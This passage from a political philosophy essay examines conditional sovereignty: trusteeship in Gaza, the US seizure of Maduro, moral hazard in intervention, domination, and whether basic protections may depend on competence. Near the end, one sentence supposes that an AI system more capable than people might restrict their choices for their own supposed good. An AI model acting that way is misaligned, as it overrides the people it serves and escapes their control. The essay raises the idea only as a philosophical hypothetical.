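Bain's history supports part of this. According to a Carnegie Council review of his book, King Leopold of Belgium used the international agreements of the 1880s and 1890s, which promised to protect Africans, as cover for plundering the Congo. British critics then appealed to the same agreements against him, but the language of trust had already helped him acquire power over his victims. Bain traces the idea of trusteeship from there through the League's mandates to the UN missions of the 1990s.

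A supporter of trusteeship can answer that the equality of states does little for a Somali family living under a warlord. The family was not governing itself before the trustee came, so it is hard to see what self-government it would lose. This is a good answer when armed men have already taken all power and a trustee offers a way to elections, but it gets weaker with time. Bosnians have voted in national elections since 1996, and a foreigner they cannot vote out may still overrule the people they elect. Jackson and Bain identify a real loss of standing that peace and clean water do not make up for, but they do not show that avoiding it is always worth a war. Many Timorese in September 1999 would have thought it absurd to refuse a UN administration for the sake of equality.

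### Gaza

Gaza has the most ambitious new trusteeship, but it does not fit the theory well. It is not a member of the UN, so Article 78 does not protect it, and it collapsed because of war, not because a poor government lost control of its countryside. Hamas, the Islamist movement that had ruled Gaza since 2007, attacked Israel in October 2023, and Israel's response destroyed most of the territory. The conservators proposed in *Foreign Policy* in 1992 were meant to rebuild institutions that had failed on their own, whereas in Gaza a neighbouring army had broken them and still held much of the land.

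An earlier study, *Whose Brother's Keeper?*, proposed three conditions for a legitimate trusteeship: the consent of the local population, international approval and participation, and a lack of local institutions able to govern. It concluded that the Palestinian territories did not meet them. Since then, the war has wrecked many of Gaza's institutions and the Security Council has given its approval, but nobody has asked the population for its consent.

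The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2803 on 17 November 2025 by thirteen votes to none, with Russia and China abstaining. It endorsed Donald Trump's plan to end the war in Gaza and welcomed a Board of Peace, chaired by Trump, as the territory's transitional administration. The Board may supervise a committee of Palestinian technocrats that runs daily services, control reconstruction and its funding, and regulate movement in and out. The resolution also authorised an International Stabilization Force to help disarm armed groups and train police. The Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, welcomed the resolution, while Hamas rejected it.

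Two tests determine when outside control should end:

- The Board hands over Gaza once the Palestinian Authority has "satisfactorily completed" a programme of reform. The resolution does not name anyone to decide when that has happened.
- Israeli forces withdraw according to standards, milestones and timeframes linked to disarmament. The Israeli military, the stabilization force, the United States and the other states guaranteeing the ceasefire must agree on these. Israel may also keep troops along a security perimeter until it faces no renewed threat from Gaza.

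Palestinians do not help judge either test, while Israel has a say in setting the milestones that would require its army to leave. Israel has serious reasons to insist on disarmament after the attack of 2023, but its say over the milestones also lets it prolong its presence. The Board must report to the Security Council every six months, so it is under more formal oversight than Fearon and Laitin found in 2004. But the Board's chairman is the president of a country with a veto on the Council, so the Council cannot correct the Board against his wishes.

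By November 2026 little of the plan was working. In its second report, the Board accused both Israel and Hamas of breaking their commitments and warned that the ceasefire could collapse (Cornwell, *Trump's Board of Peace faults Israel and Hamas*, 2026). Israel had neither let the technocratic committee start work in Gaza nor approved arrangements for the police, which also delayed the stabilization force, according to *Board Of Peace Delivers Bleak Report On Gaza* (ETV Bharat, 2026). Israeli restrictions and a lack of money were holding up supplies for a second winter in tents.

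Hamas had accepted the Board's disarmament plan on 30 July, according to The Times of Israel's *Board of Peace delivers bleak update to Security Council*. Israel objected that the plan would not make Hamas give up all its weapons. The Board mostly avoided confronting Israel before the Israeli election on 27 October, but the November report argued that blocking the new administration left Hamas in power. In Fearon and Laitin's account, a local ruler holds back the growth of a new state because he fears losing his protectors. Hamas had reasons to resist being replaced, but Israel was also keeping the new administration out.

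On 30 November the Board's envoy, Nickolay Mladenov, told the Security Council that nobody could still claim that compliance "cannot be measured", according to JNS's *Board of Peace envoy* (2026). He praised Israel for recently approving the entry of the stabilization force, criticised it for strikes that were killing civilians, and urged Hamas to disarm. Inspectors can count rifles and aid lorries, but a count cannot settle the dispute, ongoing since July, over how many weapons Hamas must surrender before Israel has to move.

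The resolution sets one limit that does not depend on judging anyone's performance. The authority it gives the Board and the force expires on 31 December 2027 unless the Council extends it, and Russia or China could veto an extension. Bosnia's High Representative has never faced such a deadline. But the resolution does not specify who would govern Gaza after the deadline if the Palestinian Authority had not yet met its conditions.

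## What happens to the weak when the strong set the test

Israel and the United States both have a say in when outside control of Gaza ends, and neither is neutral. Most assessors in earlier cases also had their own interests. Supporters of conditional sovereignty know this but still want conditions, because unconditional sovereignty protects governments even when they are killing people.

### The case for conditions

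The doctrines differ in what they threaten to take away, but they share an argument:

1. A state's protection from outsiders exists for the sake of the people who live there.
2. If that protection has no conditions, rulers can use it to harm those people.
3. Outsiders can detect the harm and correct it.

So a state should lose some of its protection when its rulers do enough harm.

Premise 1 is right but incomplete. Hardly anyone thinks a government's immunity is valuable in itself, but non-intervention also keeps countries from going to war over who should govern a third, and they still need that when the third country's government turns brutal. Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, gave another reason in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that people have an interest in settling their own political struggles, so foreigners should presume that a state belongs to its people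 unless its government massacres or enslaves them. Ordinary bad government therefore weakens one reason for leaving a country alone, but not the others.

Cambodia is good evidence for premise 2. The Khmer Rouge had caused well over a million deaths by the time Vietnam invaded in December 1978 and drove them out. Vietnam acted largely because the Khmer Rouge had been attacking its border, but the invasion ended the killing. The UN General Assembly called for foreign troops to leave, and for years it let the ousted regime's representatives keep Cambodia's seat.

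Rwanda fits the premise less well than people often assume, because sovereignty was only a small part of why the international community failed Rwandans so badly, a failure that Lupel and Verdeja's *Responding to Genocide* says observers struggled to explain afterwards. When the genocide began in April 1994, the UN already had about 2,500 peacekeepers in the country with its government's consent, and the Security Council cut the force to 270. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reflections on R2P as a New Normative Settling Point* presents the Responsibility to Protect as a balance between that indifference and NATO's unilateral war over Kosovo, but relaxing the rule against intervention helps only where somebody wants to intervene.

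Premise 3 is the weakest. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Fundamentals of Genocide and Mass Atrocity Prevention* admits that successes are "all too few" and that people dispute the results of programmes hailed as successes. Detection is also harder than it looks, even for an assessor with no stake in the result.

### An honest assessor's errors

As a hypothetical example, suppose 5 of 100 weak states are committing atrocities. A zealous assessor catches 90 percent of the guilty states and wrongly accuses 10 percent of the innocent ones. On average, it accuses 4.5 guilty states and 9.5 innocent ones, so about two-thirds of its accusations are false. A cautious assessor catches only 60 percent of the guilty states but wrongly accuses just 1 percent of the innocent ones, so on average it accuses 3 guilty states and about 1 innocent one.

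The zealous assessor is wrong so often because innocent states outnumber guilty ones by 19 to 1. Compared with the cautious assessor, it catches 1.5 more guilty states and accuses 8.55 more innocent ones, which is 5.7 false accusations for each extra true one. To stop a massacre, that ratio is reasonable if an accusation brings a team of investigators, but far too high if it brings bombers. An assessor should therefore need more evidence when the accused state stands to lose more.

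Now suppose the cautious assessor ignores its allies, which make up 40 of the 100 states and commit atrocities as often as the others do. It looks only at the remaining 60, of which 3 are guilty.

| Assessor | Guilty states flagged | Innocent states flagged | Share of accusations that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zealous | 4.5 of 5 | 9.5 of 95 | 32% |
| Cautious | 3 of 5 | 0.95 of 95 | 76% |
| Cautious, ignoring 40 allies | 1.8 of 5 | 0.57 of 95 | 76% |

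When this assessor ignores allies, the last column does not change. Anyone who audits its accusations will find them as reliable as before, because the bias is in its failure to accuse allies.

The bias also lets guilty governments avoid being flagged without reforming. A government outside the alliance lowers its chance of being flagged from 60 percent to 1 percent if it stops killing people, but it can lower that chance to zero by joining the alliance, even if it keeps killing people. Real alliances protect their members less completely, but a government that finds reform difficult still has an obvious reason to look for a patron before trying to reform.

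### Stakes and resistance

An assessor can be biased without lying if it requires less evidence when it wants to act. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence, that a government is guilty. Acting against a guilty government does good worth *B*, and acting against an innocent one does harm worth *C*. A disinterested assessor acts when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). If *B* and *C* are both 10, it acts once guilt is more likely than not.

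Suppose the assessor gains *G* from acting whether or not the government is guilty, perhaps because it wants a naval base or a friendlier regime. It will act when *p* is greater than (*C* − *G*)/(*B* + *C*). If *G* is 6, a 20 percent chance of guilt is enough. Its officials may sincerely believe that they are applying the same standard as everyone else.

In 1935 Italy had such an interest in finding that Ethiopia had failed, and Greece had one in keeping Macedonia unrecognised. In both cases a more neutral body had looked at the question and disagreed, but the interested state got its way, at least for a time. A separate assessor helps only if other governments act on its findings.

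Resistance has the opposite effect. If the target can inflict a loss of *K* on anyone who acts against it, the assessor needs a *p* above (*C* + *K*)/(*B* + *C*). With *K* at 6, it needs to be more than 80 percent sure. Once *K* reaches *B*, no evidence is strong enough, and a state with nuclear weapons or a veto is usually in that position. Even criticizing such a state can be too risky. In 2022 the UN's human rights office reported that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. The Human Rights Council, made up of 47 elected states, voted 19 to 17 against debating the report.

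Defenders of selective enforcement reply that rescuing some people is better than rescuing nobody. They are right about any particular rescue. It would have been absurd to tell Rwandans in 1994 that nobody could help them because nobody had stopped China from taking over Tibet in the 1950s. But the argument is weaker as a defence of a general rule, because governments learn from the pattern that weapons and patrons protect them more reliably than good conduct does. The states left to face the test are those too poor or isolated to get either.

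### Governing for the assessor

A weak government that cannot escape the test may try to pass it without governing much better. Outsiders mostly see laws, reports and official statistics, so a government with little money will be tempted to spend it on those rather than on medicine for clinics, which citizens would notice. In 1879, for example, Romania's parliament removed the religious bar to citizenship but left most Jews without citizenship.

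Development researchers have found the same habit where less was at stake. Around 2009 Global Integrity, an American research group, gave Uganda's anti-corruption laws 99 points out of 100, one of the best scores in the world, but it found an enormous gap between those laws and their enforcement.

The World Bank's *Doing Business* rankings show how both the governments being graded and the institution grading them can distort a test. India's government made a high rank a national goal and climbed from 142nd to 63rd in five years. Some of the reforms were real, but the Bank collected its Indian data only in Delhi and Mumbai, so a change that reached no other city could still raise the country's score. In 2021, investigators found that Bank staff had altered data to improve China's position when the Bank wanted Chinese support for a capital increase, and the Bank scrapped the rankings. A bad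 score did only some harm to a country's reputation and perhaps to investment. A government would presumably try harder to look good if its independence depended on the result.

Laws passed for show can still help. The political scientist Beth Simmons found in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that human rights treaties improved governments' conduct mainly in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. People there had some freedom to organise and sue, and a reason to do it. So outside standards can help where citizens can use them. They help least the people premise 2 was about, whose government lets nobody sue it.

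### The hope of rescue

If a government loses its protection when it commits atrocities, its enemies have a reason to want atrocities. Economists call it "moral hazard" when protection against a risk leads people to take more of it, as when a driver with theft insurance parks on a worse street. Kuperman applied the idea to civil war in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008). He argues that governments commit most genocidal violence in response to rebellion, so if the hope of rescue encourages weak groups to rebel, it will cause some of the killing that the rescuers want to prevent.

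He starts from a puzzle. Of 268 disadvantaged ethnic or communal groups in a 1995 count, only 22 were fighting a substantial rebellion. A group that is likely to be massacred if it rebels has every reason to stay quiet, so the few that do rebel need explaining. Kuperman considers five explanations:

1. The group does not believe the government's threats.
2. It expects to suffer violence anyway, so it has little to lose.
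3. It expects to win alone at a tolerable cost.
4. It expects intervention to let it win at a tolerable cost.
5. It is not acting on a strategy at all.

He tested them on Bosnia and Kosovo by interviewing at least a dozen leaders from each rebel side and checking their accounts against press reports from the time and interviews with their opponents.

Bosnia's Muslim leaders could have avoided an armed secession by staying in what was left of Yugoslavia or by dividing Bosnia into ethnic cantons before it seceded. A European plan of March 1992 would have given the Muslim cantons 44 percent of the territory, equal to the Muslim share of the population. The leaders accepted versions of both options and then backed out. They knew the Serbs were much stronger, and most expected several thousand deaths. Omer Behmen, a powerful figure in the ruling party, told Kuperman that their side had to hold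 out until foreign governments stepped in.

American officials urged Bosnia's president, Alija Izetbegović, to drop the plan to divide the country into cantons, and promised to recognize Bosnia without it. They hoped recognition would deter the Serbs, but they had no plan to defend the new state if it did not. The war killed about 100,000 people, and in 1995 the Bosnian Muslims accepted a division of the country much like the one they had rejected.

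In Kosovo the Albanians avoided armed revolt for most of the 1990s and gained little by it, although they suffered much worse discrimination than Bosnia's Muslims had. The guerrillas of the Kosovo Liberation Army launched a full rebellion in 1998, knowing that Serb forces would take revenge on civilians. One of their commanders, Emrush Xhemajli, said their attacks had no military value and were meant to make the enemy "show its real face". Dugi Gorani, an Albanian negotiator, recalled that everyone understood that "the more civilians die, intervention comes nearer". After NATO started bombing Yugoslavia in 1999, Serb forces expelled about 850,000 Albanians and killed around 10,000, but the rebels told Kuperman they had no regrets.

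The Kosovo evidence is very strong, because men with strong reason to deny the strategy described it openly. The evidence from Bosnia is more doubtful. Kuperman rejects the second explanation there because the Muslims were safe until they pursued secession, and few of the leaders he interviewed claimed otherwise. But Serb leaders in Bosnia had been arming since 1991, and a Muslim who had watched the war in Croatia could reasonably doubt that safety under Belgrade would last. Most of the leaders also said that, in hindsight, they would still have seceded, but later and better armed.

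A rough calculation shows why the second explanation matters so much. Suppose a group's leaders value independence at 100 and the damage from retaliation at 30. With a 10 percent chance of winning, the expected gain from revolt is 10, less than the damage, so they stay quiet. If hope of rescue raises the chance to 40 percent, the expected gain is 40 and they fight. But if they think there is an 80 percent chance that the same violence will come even if they do nothing, revolt adds only 6 to the expected damage, and they will fight without any hope of rescue. Bílková's *Some Caution, Please* argues that the theory should include this probability of genocidal violence, and warns against borrowing a concept from insurance too quickly. The calculation also leaves out the villagers, who bear most of the retaliation, and leaders may not give full weight to their deaths.

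Bellamy and Williams (2012), in *On the limits of moral hazard*, dispute how much the theory explains. If hope of rescue were an important cause of revolt, rebellions and mass killings should have become more common as the idea of a responsibility to protect spread. Instead, both had become less common since the early 1990s. They also doubt that the theory explains the revolt in Darfur, in western Sudan, which Kuperman cites as proof that the problem extends beyond the Balkans. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks moral hazard drives civil wars in general. But many other things changed after the Cold War, so the decline cannot show that hope of rescue never tipped a particular group into revolt. Kuperman had also never claimed that it caused all genocidal violence.

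Kydd and Straus (2013), in *The Road to Hell?*, use a game-theoretic model to weigh two opposing effects of intervention. A credible threat of intervention can deter a government from killing civilians, but intervention also strengthens the rebels and makes war less harmful to them, which encourages revolt. In the model, an intervener can offset the second effect if it is fairly neutral between the two sides and penalizes the leaders who decide to kill. Kydd (2022) develops this distinction for Syria in *Penalizing Atrocities*, arguing that outsiders who help the rebels until neither side can win cause the government to commit more atrocities, whereas penalties for atrocities make killing civilians less attractive without promising the rebels a victory. *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* uses a different model and likewise finds that interventions that make war uniformly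 less destructive increase the chance of conflict.

Kuperman's remedy is close to this. He would refuse to intervene on the side of rebels unless the government's response was grossly disproportionate, and would spend far more on winning concessions for groups that stay peaceful. He admits that this could entrench oppressive governments. Rebels may also not believe the refusal. NATO officials said repeatedly that they would not act as the rebels' air force in Kosovo, and the rebels correctly guessed that pictures of dead civilians would change their minds. Rewarding peaceful groups is the better half of the proposal, since it would have been a good idea in Kosovo whether or not the theory is true.

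### Living at another's discretion

The harms so far all come from using the test badly, but the philosopher Philip Pettit describes one that remains even if the strong use it well. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. The slave can do as he likes only as long as the master stays kind, so he has to watch the master's moods and keep his goodwill. Pettit calls this domination, meaning that one party has the power to interfere in another's choices and the other has no control over how that power is used. Interference therefore need not be domination, as when citizens live under a law that they helped to make and can challenge.

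A weak state subject to a vague condition is in much the same position as the slave. Its powerful neighbour may never act on the condition, but the government still has to consider how the neighbour will view each decision. It may vote with the neighbour at the United Nations or give the neighbour's companies a contract to be safe. An observer who counts interventions will find nothing wrong, because no one has coerced the government.

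One reply is that a weak state's citizens are dominated too, by their own rulers. A dissident whom the police can arrest at any time is subject to the president's discretion far more directly than the president is subject to Washington's or Moscow's. A rule against foreign intervention protects the president's power over that dissident.

Pettit can accept most of this. When he applied his theory to international relations in 2010, he gave the full claim against outside control only to states that represent their people effectively, so a dictatorship does not qualify. But that does not entitle anyone strong enough to remove the dictator. On his theory, what matters is whether the people end up with more control over whoever governs them. The Timorese gained such control because the UN administration in East Timor gave way to an elected government within three years. If a foreign overseer replaces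 the dictator but answers only to voters in its own country, the people still live under a ruler they do not control, though perhaps a milder one.

Weak states are less dominated by a condition if they help to write it, if its threshold is fixed in advance, and if they can appeal. The African Union's right to intervene in its members comes closest to this. But leaders who can control the test may use that control to protect each other from it. The Union has seriously tried to use its right without consent only once. In December 2015 its security council authorised 5,000 troops for Burundi, where the government was killing opponents, and said they might go in even if Burundi refused. Burundi refused, and a month later the Union's heads of state, few of whom wanted to set a precedent, declined to send the troops.

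An unconditional rule does not free weak states from domination either. The United States did not need a doctrine of conditional sovereignty to arm the contras in Nicaragua. But a condition gives the strong state an excuse, which makes its power easier to use because other governments are less sure that they should object.

### "Unwilling or unable"

Governments also use the 2001 commission's phrase "unwilling or unable" to justify force against armed groups abroad. Article 51 of the UN Charter lets a state defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Supporters of the test say that a state attacked by a militia based in another country may strike the militia there without the host government's permission if that government is unwilling or unable to stop it.

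There is a serious case for this, since a state should not have to put up with deadly raids because its neighbour is weak. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that states must not knowingly let their territory be used to harm other states. That duty concerns conduct, whereas the word "unable" adds a test of capacity. A government does not breach the duty by losing a border province to a militia, but the test still exposes it to foreign bombing on top of the militia.

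The Court drew this distinction in 2005 when it rejected Uganda's claim to have invaded Congo in self-defence. It noted that rebels had operated in remote border mountains where neither government could control them, and it refused to treat Congo's inaction as toleration. It did not decide whether a state may ever use force in self-defence against large attacks by an armed group acting alone.

The state that wants to use force also decides whether the other state has failed to deal with the threat. In 2008 Colombia bombed a camp of the FARC, a guerrilla movement, just inside Ecuador, without first asking Ecuador to act. Colombian officials feared that someone would warn the guerrillas, and they may have been right, but Ecuador had no chance to show whether it would deal with the camp. In 2014 the United States told the Security Council that Syria could not and would not confront the Islamic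 State's bases, and began bombing them. Turkey later claimed self-defence for attacks in Syria on Kurdish-led forces that the United States had armed. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks proposed in 2012 that, before using force, a state should normally seek the other state's consent, ask it to deal with the threat, and give it a reasonable time to act. These steps would expose the most careless claims, but the attacking state would still judge its own case.

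Weak states could hardly use the test in return. In 1976 a bomb on a Cuban airliner killed 73 people. Venezuela charged Luis Posada Carriles, a Cuban exile and Venezuelan citizen, with planning the attack, but he escaped from prison before the case was over. When he turned up in the United States in 2005, Venezuela asked for his extradition. An American immigration judge ruled that he might face torture in Venezuela, and he lived in Florida until his death in 2018. Venezuela could not realistically have sent commandos to Miami to seize him. Self-defence would also have been a poor legal argument so long after the attack, and the judge's concern may have been justified.

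### Venezuela, January 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed Venezuela's air defences, seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife in Caracas, and took them to New York to stand trial. Venezuela's interior minister said at least 100 people died, according to Just Security's *U.S. Allies and Adversaries’ Reactions to Operation Absolute Resolve to Capture Maduro*. American officials gave several reasons that were not very consistent with one another.

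The United States mainly justified the operation as law enforcement. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that there was no war, only the arrest of an indicted drug trafficker. South Africa's delegate gave the standard answer, that one state may not enforce its criminal law inside another without consent. But the Justice Department's own lawyers had conceded, in a passage quoted by the Church of the Brethren, that the planned operation would be "an armed conflict under international law".

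Penley (2026) reports in *UN Ambassador Waltz defends US capture of Maduro* that Waltz also invoked self-defence under Article 51. The administration already claimed to be in an armed conflict with drug cartels and had attacked dozens of boats. Its legal memo, *Proposed War Department Operation to Support Law Enforcement Efforts in Venezuela* (2025), states that cartels had long found a safe haven in Venezuela and had flourished under Maduro. This resembles an accusation that Venezuela was unwilling to stop an armed group, but states have not normally treated drug smuggling, however deadly, as an armed attack. The memo seems to reflect doubts too, since, according to the Californian broadcaster KEYT, it did not assess the threat from Maduro as sufficient to justify an attack on Venezuela itself.

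Pompilio (2026), in *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*, describes the memo as a defence under both domestic and international law. But the memo set out to answer whether the president could order the operation consistently with domestic law. Just Security's commentary on the memo, *The Trump Administration’s Theory of Constitutional War Powers*, sums up its theory as "The President Could Decide". Under that theory, the president alone judges the other state, which has nowhere to contest the facts.

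Another American argument made sovereignty conditional outright. Waltz told the Council that Maduro was not a legitimate head of state after the disputed 2024 election (UN News, 2026). He asked what kind of organisation would give an "illegitimate narco-terrorist" the same treatment under the Charter as an elected president (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The House Republican Policy Committee added hyperinflation, starvation and repression to the charges.

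Much of this was true. Independent observers found no credible evidence that Maduro had won, and UN investigators had found reasonable grounds to believe that his government had committed crimes against humanity. But Article 2(4) protects states, whoever governs them. The economist Jeffrey Sachs told the Council that the issue is "not the character of the government" but whether any member may decide Venezuela's future by force (Sachs 2026, *Briefing of the UN Security Council on Venezuela January 5, 2026*).

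Several governments that rejected Maduro took the same view. Neither Chile nor Denmark recognised his government, but Chile condemned the operation and Denmark insisted that only Venezuelans could decide their future. Denmark had its own reason to care about the precedent, since Trump wanted to acquire Greenland. Argentina, however, praised the operation, and Paraguay hoped that Maduro's exit would restore democracy. In the United Nations' *Threats to international peace and security* (2026), the Venezuelan delegate objected to any state acting as "judge, party and executor". He was right about the procedure, though his government had earned little sympathy.

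The United States also had interests in Venezuela. Waltz told the Council that Washington would not let its rivals use the Western Hemisphere as a base, and in the United Nations' *UN / VENEZUELA UNITED STATES* he objected to adversaries controlling Venezuela's energy reserves. These interests make it harder to believe that the drug charges alone explain the raid, though they do not prove the charges false. Trump's pardon of Juan Orlando Hernández a month before the raid also makes it harder to believe, because an American jury had convicted Hernández, a former president of Honduras, of conspiring to import cocaine.

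The aftermath fits poorly with the argument about legitimacy. Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's vice-president, became interim president, and Trump said he was ready to work with her, although she owed her office to a president whose election Washington called illegitimate. Edmundo González, whom the United States had recognised as the winner in 2024, did not take over. Waltz told the Council that the United States was not occupying Venezuela. Guterres (2026) reminded the same meeting that two days earlier Trump had said "We are going to run the country" until there could be a safe and proper transition. Trump did not specify a test for such a transition or name anyone outside his government to judge it.

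## Whether a person's basic protection may depend on competence

Supporters of conditional sovereignty can argue that a brutal government's immunity was never for its own benefit. The same argument doesn't work for a person, whose protection is for her own benefit. If a court takes control of a woman's money because she manages it badly, she loses a protection that was meant for her. She has usually harmed only herself, whereas governments lose their immunity for what happens to other people. Courts do take away people's liberty for their conduct, as when they jail a thief, but a person, like a poor state, can lack competence through no fault of her own.

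A test of competence could threaten a person's moral status and, separately, her right to run her own life. Moral status concerns whether a person's interests count as fully as anyone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* explains that the highest degree of moral status includes a very stringent presumption against destroying a being or experimenting on it. On the ordinary view, a small child has full moral status, although her parents decide where she lives and what medicine she takes. An adult who loses control of her affairs need not count for less either, though guardians have often treated such people as if they did.

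### Equality above a minimum

People differ in intelligence, self-control and almost everything else that might explain why human beings matter so much. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls explained how they could still be equals by comparing them to points inside a circle. A point near the centre is no more inside the circle than a point near the edge, so he called being inside a range property. He argued that the range property that matters for justice is the capacity to form a view of one's own good and to act from a sense of justice. Anyone with a minimum of this capacity has a claim to equal justice, and having more of it brings no larger claim. Rawls thought nearly everyone met the minimum, and he included infants because they have the potential to meet it.

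Critics ask why being inside the circle should matter more than distance from its centre. If a sense of justice is important enough to give people a special status, a stronger sense of justice should presumably give them a higher status.

The political philosopher Ian Carter answered in 2011 with the idea of opacity respect, a duty not to grade people by their abilities once they meet the minimum. On his account, respecting someone's dignity means treating her as an agent without measuring the abilities that make her one. An official who ranked citizens by their powers of reasoning would wrong even those he ranked highest, because he would be treating their minds as open to inspection. Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, argues that societies construct status and ought to base it on the range property, not on the varying abilities beneath it.

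Taken literally, a duty to ignore other people's abilities might forbid an employer to test applicants or a friend to doubt another friend's judgement. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, discusses two ways to limit this duty. It might bind only the state in its dealings with citizens. Or it might require individuals to ignore only each other's basic capacities as agents, while the state must also ignore certain other abilities. Either version allows driving tests and job interviews.

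Carter's argument would matter most if someone invented a good way to rank people. *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* warns that reliably identifying some people as biologically more moral than others would challenge egalitarian ideals, and that even a bogus science of this kind could lead to arbitrary inequalities in political power. Opacity respect gives a reason to ignore such rankings even if they are accurate. But it protects only people who qualify for it, and somebody has to examine the others closely enough to decide that they don't.

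### People below the minimum

A minimum on a continuous scale always separates people who hardly differ. This is tolerable for a speed limit, where little depends on one mile an hour, but much harder to defend when full moral status depends on the minimum. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, makes a similar objection to absolute moral rules. If torture is never permissible, then an act that barely counts as torture is forbidden even to prevent a catastrophe, while an act almost as bad for the victim may be allowed.

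The minimum also leaves out some human beings. McMahan considers conscious people whose mental capacities and potential are no higher than those of the most developed animals. Most people think it would be permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs would save a human life. No one in his society proposes killing a human being with similar capacities, even to save several others. He thinks no one has yet reconciled these beliefs. Mental capacity cannot explain the difference. Species membership might, but many people who accept research on human embryos do not seem to think it is enough.

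The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* notes that critics find such comparisons unnecessary and offensive. McMahan accepts that raising the question could worsen the treatment of people who have already suffered much neglect and cruelty. But he points out that the philosophers who introduced the comparison took disabled people's equal standing for granted and wanted better treatment for animals.

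Making a person's basic protection depend on competence is dangerous. Between January 1940 and August 1941, the Nazi T4 programme gassed about 70,000 patients from German institutions. Staff filled in a form for each patient, recording among other things what work the patient could do. Medical experts then marked the form for life or death, usually without meeting the patient. More careful examinations would have corrected some mistakes about who could work, but they would not have made the killing any less wrong.

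Rawls called moral personality sufficient for equal justice but did not claim that it was necessary. He admitted that people who permanently lack it might present a difficulty, which he set aside. Other philosophers fill the gap by appealing to species or to human relationships, but each answer has its own problems. Relationships, for instance, seem a poor basis for protecting such a person if she has no living relatives, though most people think society owes her care too. Still, almost everyone is more certain that killing her for her organs would be wrong than that any theory of moral status is right. The gap therefore justifies doubting the theories rather than withdrawing her protection.

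### Whether greater abilities bring higher status

If one threshold separates people from animals, there might be another above people. Allen Buchanan, an American philosopher, argued against this in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009), which considers what would happen if genetic changes greatly increased some people's abilities. His argument has roughly three steps:

1. Moral status has a threshold, and everyone above it has the same status.
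2. A being passes the threshold if it can be accountable for reasons, meaning that it can give reasons for what it does and respond to the reasons of others.
3. A being that does this far better than we do has more of the same capacity, so it has not passed a new threshold.

McMahan quotes the line that such changes would produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". Buchanan adds that people already differ greatly in these abilities and that nobody takes this as a reason to give up equality.

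The philosopher David DeGrazia replied that much more impartial and reliable beings might have a higher status. Buchanan (2011), in *Still unconvinced, but still tentative*, answers that they would be more admirable without having a higher status. He adds that if every increase in the capacity raises a being's status, then people today are not equal in status either. If status instead rises only at a second threshold, DeGrazia has to say where that threshold lies, and Buchanan thinks he has not done so.

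McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about improvements to capacities we already have, but he has doubts about new ones. Self-consciousness seems to have emerged when evolution improved several capacities that animals had, so further improvements might produce a capacity that humans lack altogether. One of his examples is the strongest kind of free will, which many people say distinguishes humans from animals but which humans may not have. Another is the ability to experience someone else's mental states directly while reflecting on them from one's own point of view.

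McMahan imagines "supra-persons", whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of any animal. Suppose it is permissible to kill one innocent person only if this is the only way to save about a thousand others from murder. McMahan finds it not implausible that saving 900 supra-persons would be enough to justify killing one ordinary person, while killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000. Human beings would still rank above animals but would no longer have the highest status. He thinks the usual view, that everyone from a disabled human to a supra-person has the same status and every animal has a lower one, is "too congenial to be true".

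This suspicion is fair, because humans drew the existing line and put themselves above it. But it doesn't show that the line is in the wrong place, and McMahan concedes that his speculations prove nothing. His examples of new capacities are also weaker than they look. A being that could feel what others feel would be a better judge of how to treat them, but it is hard to see why that would make it less wrong to sacrifice them for its sake. Buchanan has the stronger argument as long as nobody can name a capacity that would make such a difference. But he cannot rule out such a capacity, and Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so*, concludes that beings of higher status are possible and that people should avoid actions that risk creating them.

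Even if everyone's interests counted equally, some people could still lose the right to run their own lives. In a 2009 essay on paternalism and cognitive enhancement, the bioethicist Daniel Wikler asked whether greatly enhanced people could restrict everyone else's choices for their own good, as ordinary adults now restrict the choices of people with serious intellectual disabilities. A society designs its contracts, medicines and pensions for people of roughly average ability. If most people became much cleverer, they might design things that today's average adult could not manage, and that adult would become incompetent without having changed. Any assessor more capable than ordinary adults, possibly including an AI system, could use the same reasoning to restrict their choices, and might believe that doing so served their interests.

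### England's test of capacity

Adult guardianship is the arrangement that Helman and Ratner wanted to copy for collapsed states. Older laws often removed all of a person's legal powers at once because of a diagnosis. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, is much narrower. It presumes that every adult can decide for herself and asks only about a particular decision at a particular time. Someone lacks capacity for that decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes her unable to do any one of four things:

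1. understand the relevant information;
2. retain it for long enough to decide;
3. use or weigh it;
4. communicate a decision.

Others must first take all practicable steps to help her decide, and they may not treat her as incapable just because her choice is unwise. If she still lacks capacity, they must consider her wishes, feelings and beliefs, act in her best interests, and look for a less restrictive way to do so. Nobody may vote or consent to marriage on her behalf.

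The test builds on earlier judgments, including one from 1993 about a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia in Broadmoor, a secure hospital. He had gangrene in his foot and refused an amputation, though doctors first put his chance of surviving without it at 15 percent. He also believed he had had a distinguished medical career. The judge found that he understood and could weigh the facts about his foot, whatever else he believed, and he survived without the amputation.

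In 2015 a judge reached a similar result by different reasoning. A 73-year-old man with a long-standing mental illness refused to let surgeons amputate his infected foot, and was likely to die without the operation. The judge found that he lacked capacity to decide, so the decision fell to the court. After visiting him in hospital, the judge concluded that forcing the operation on him would not be in his best interests, because it went so strongly against his wishes and beliefs.

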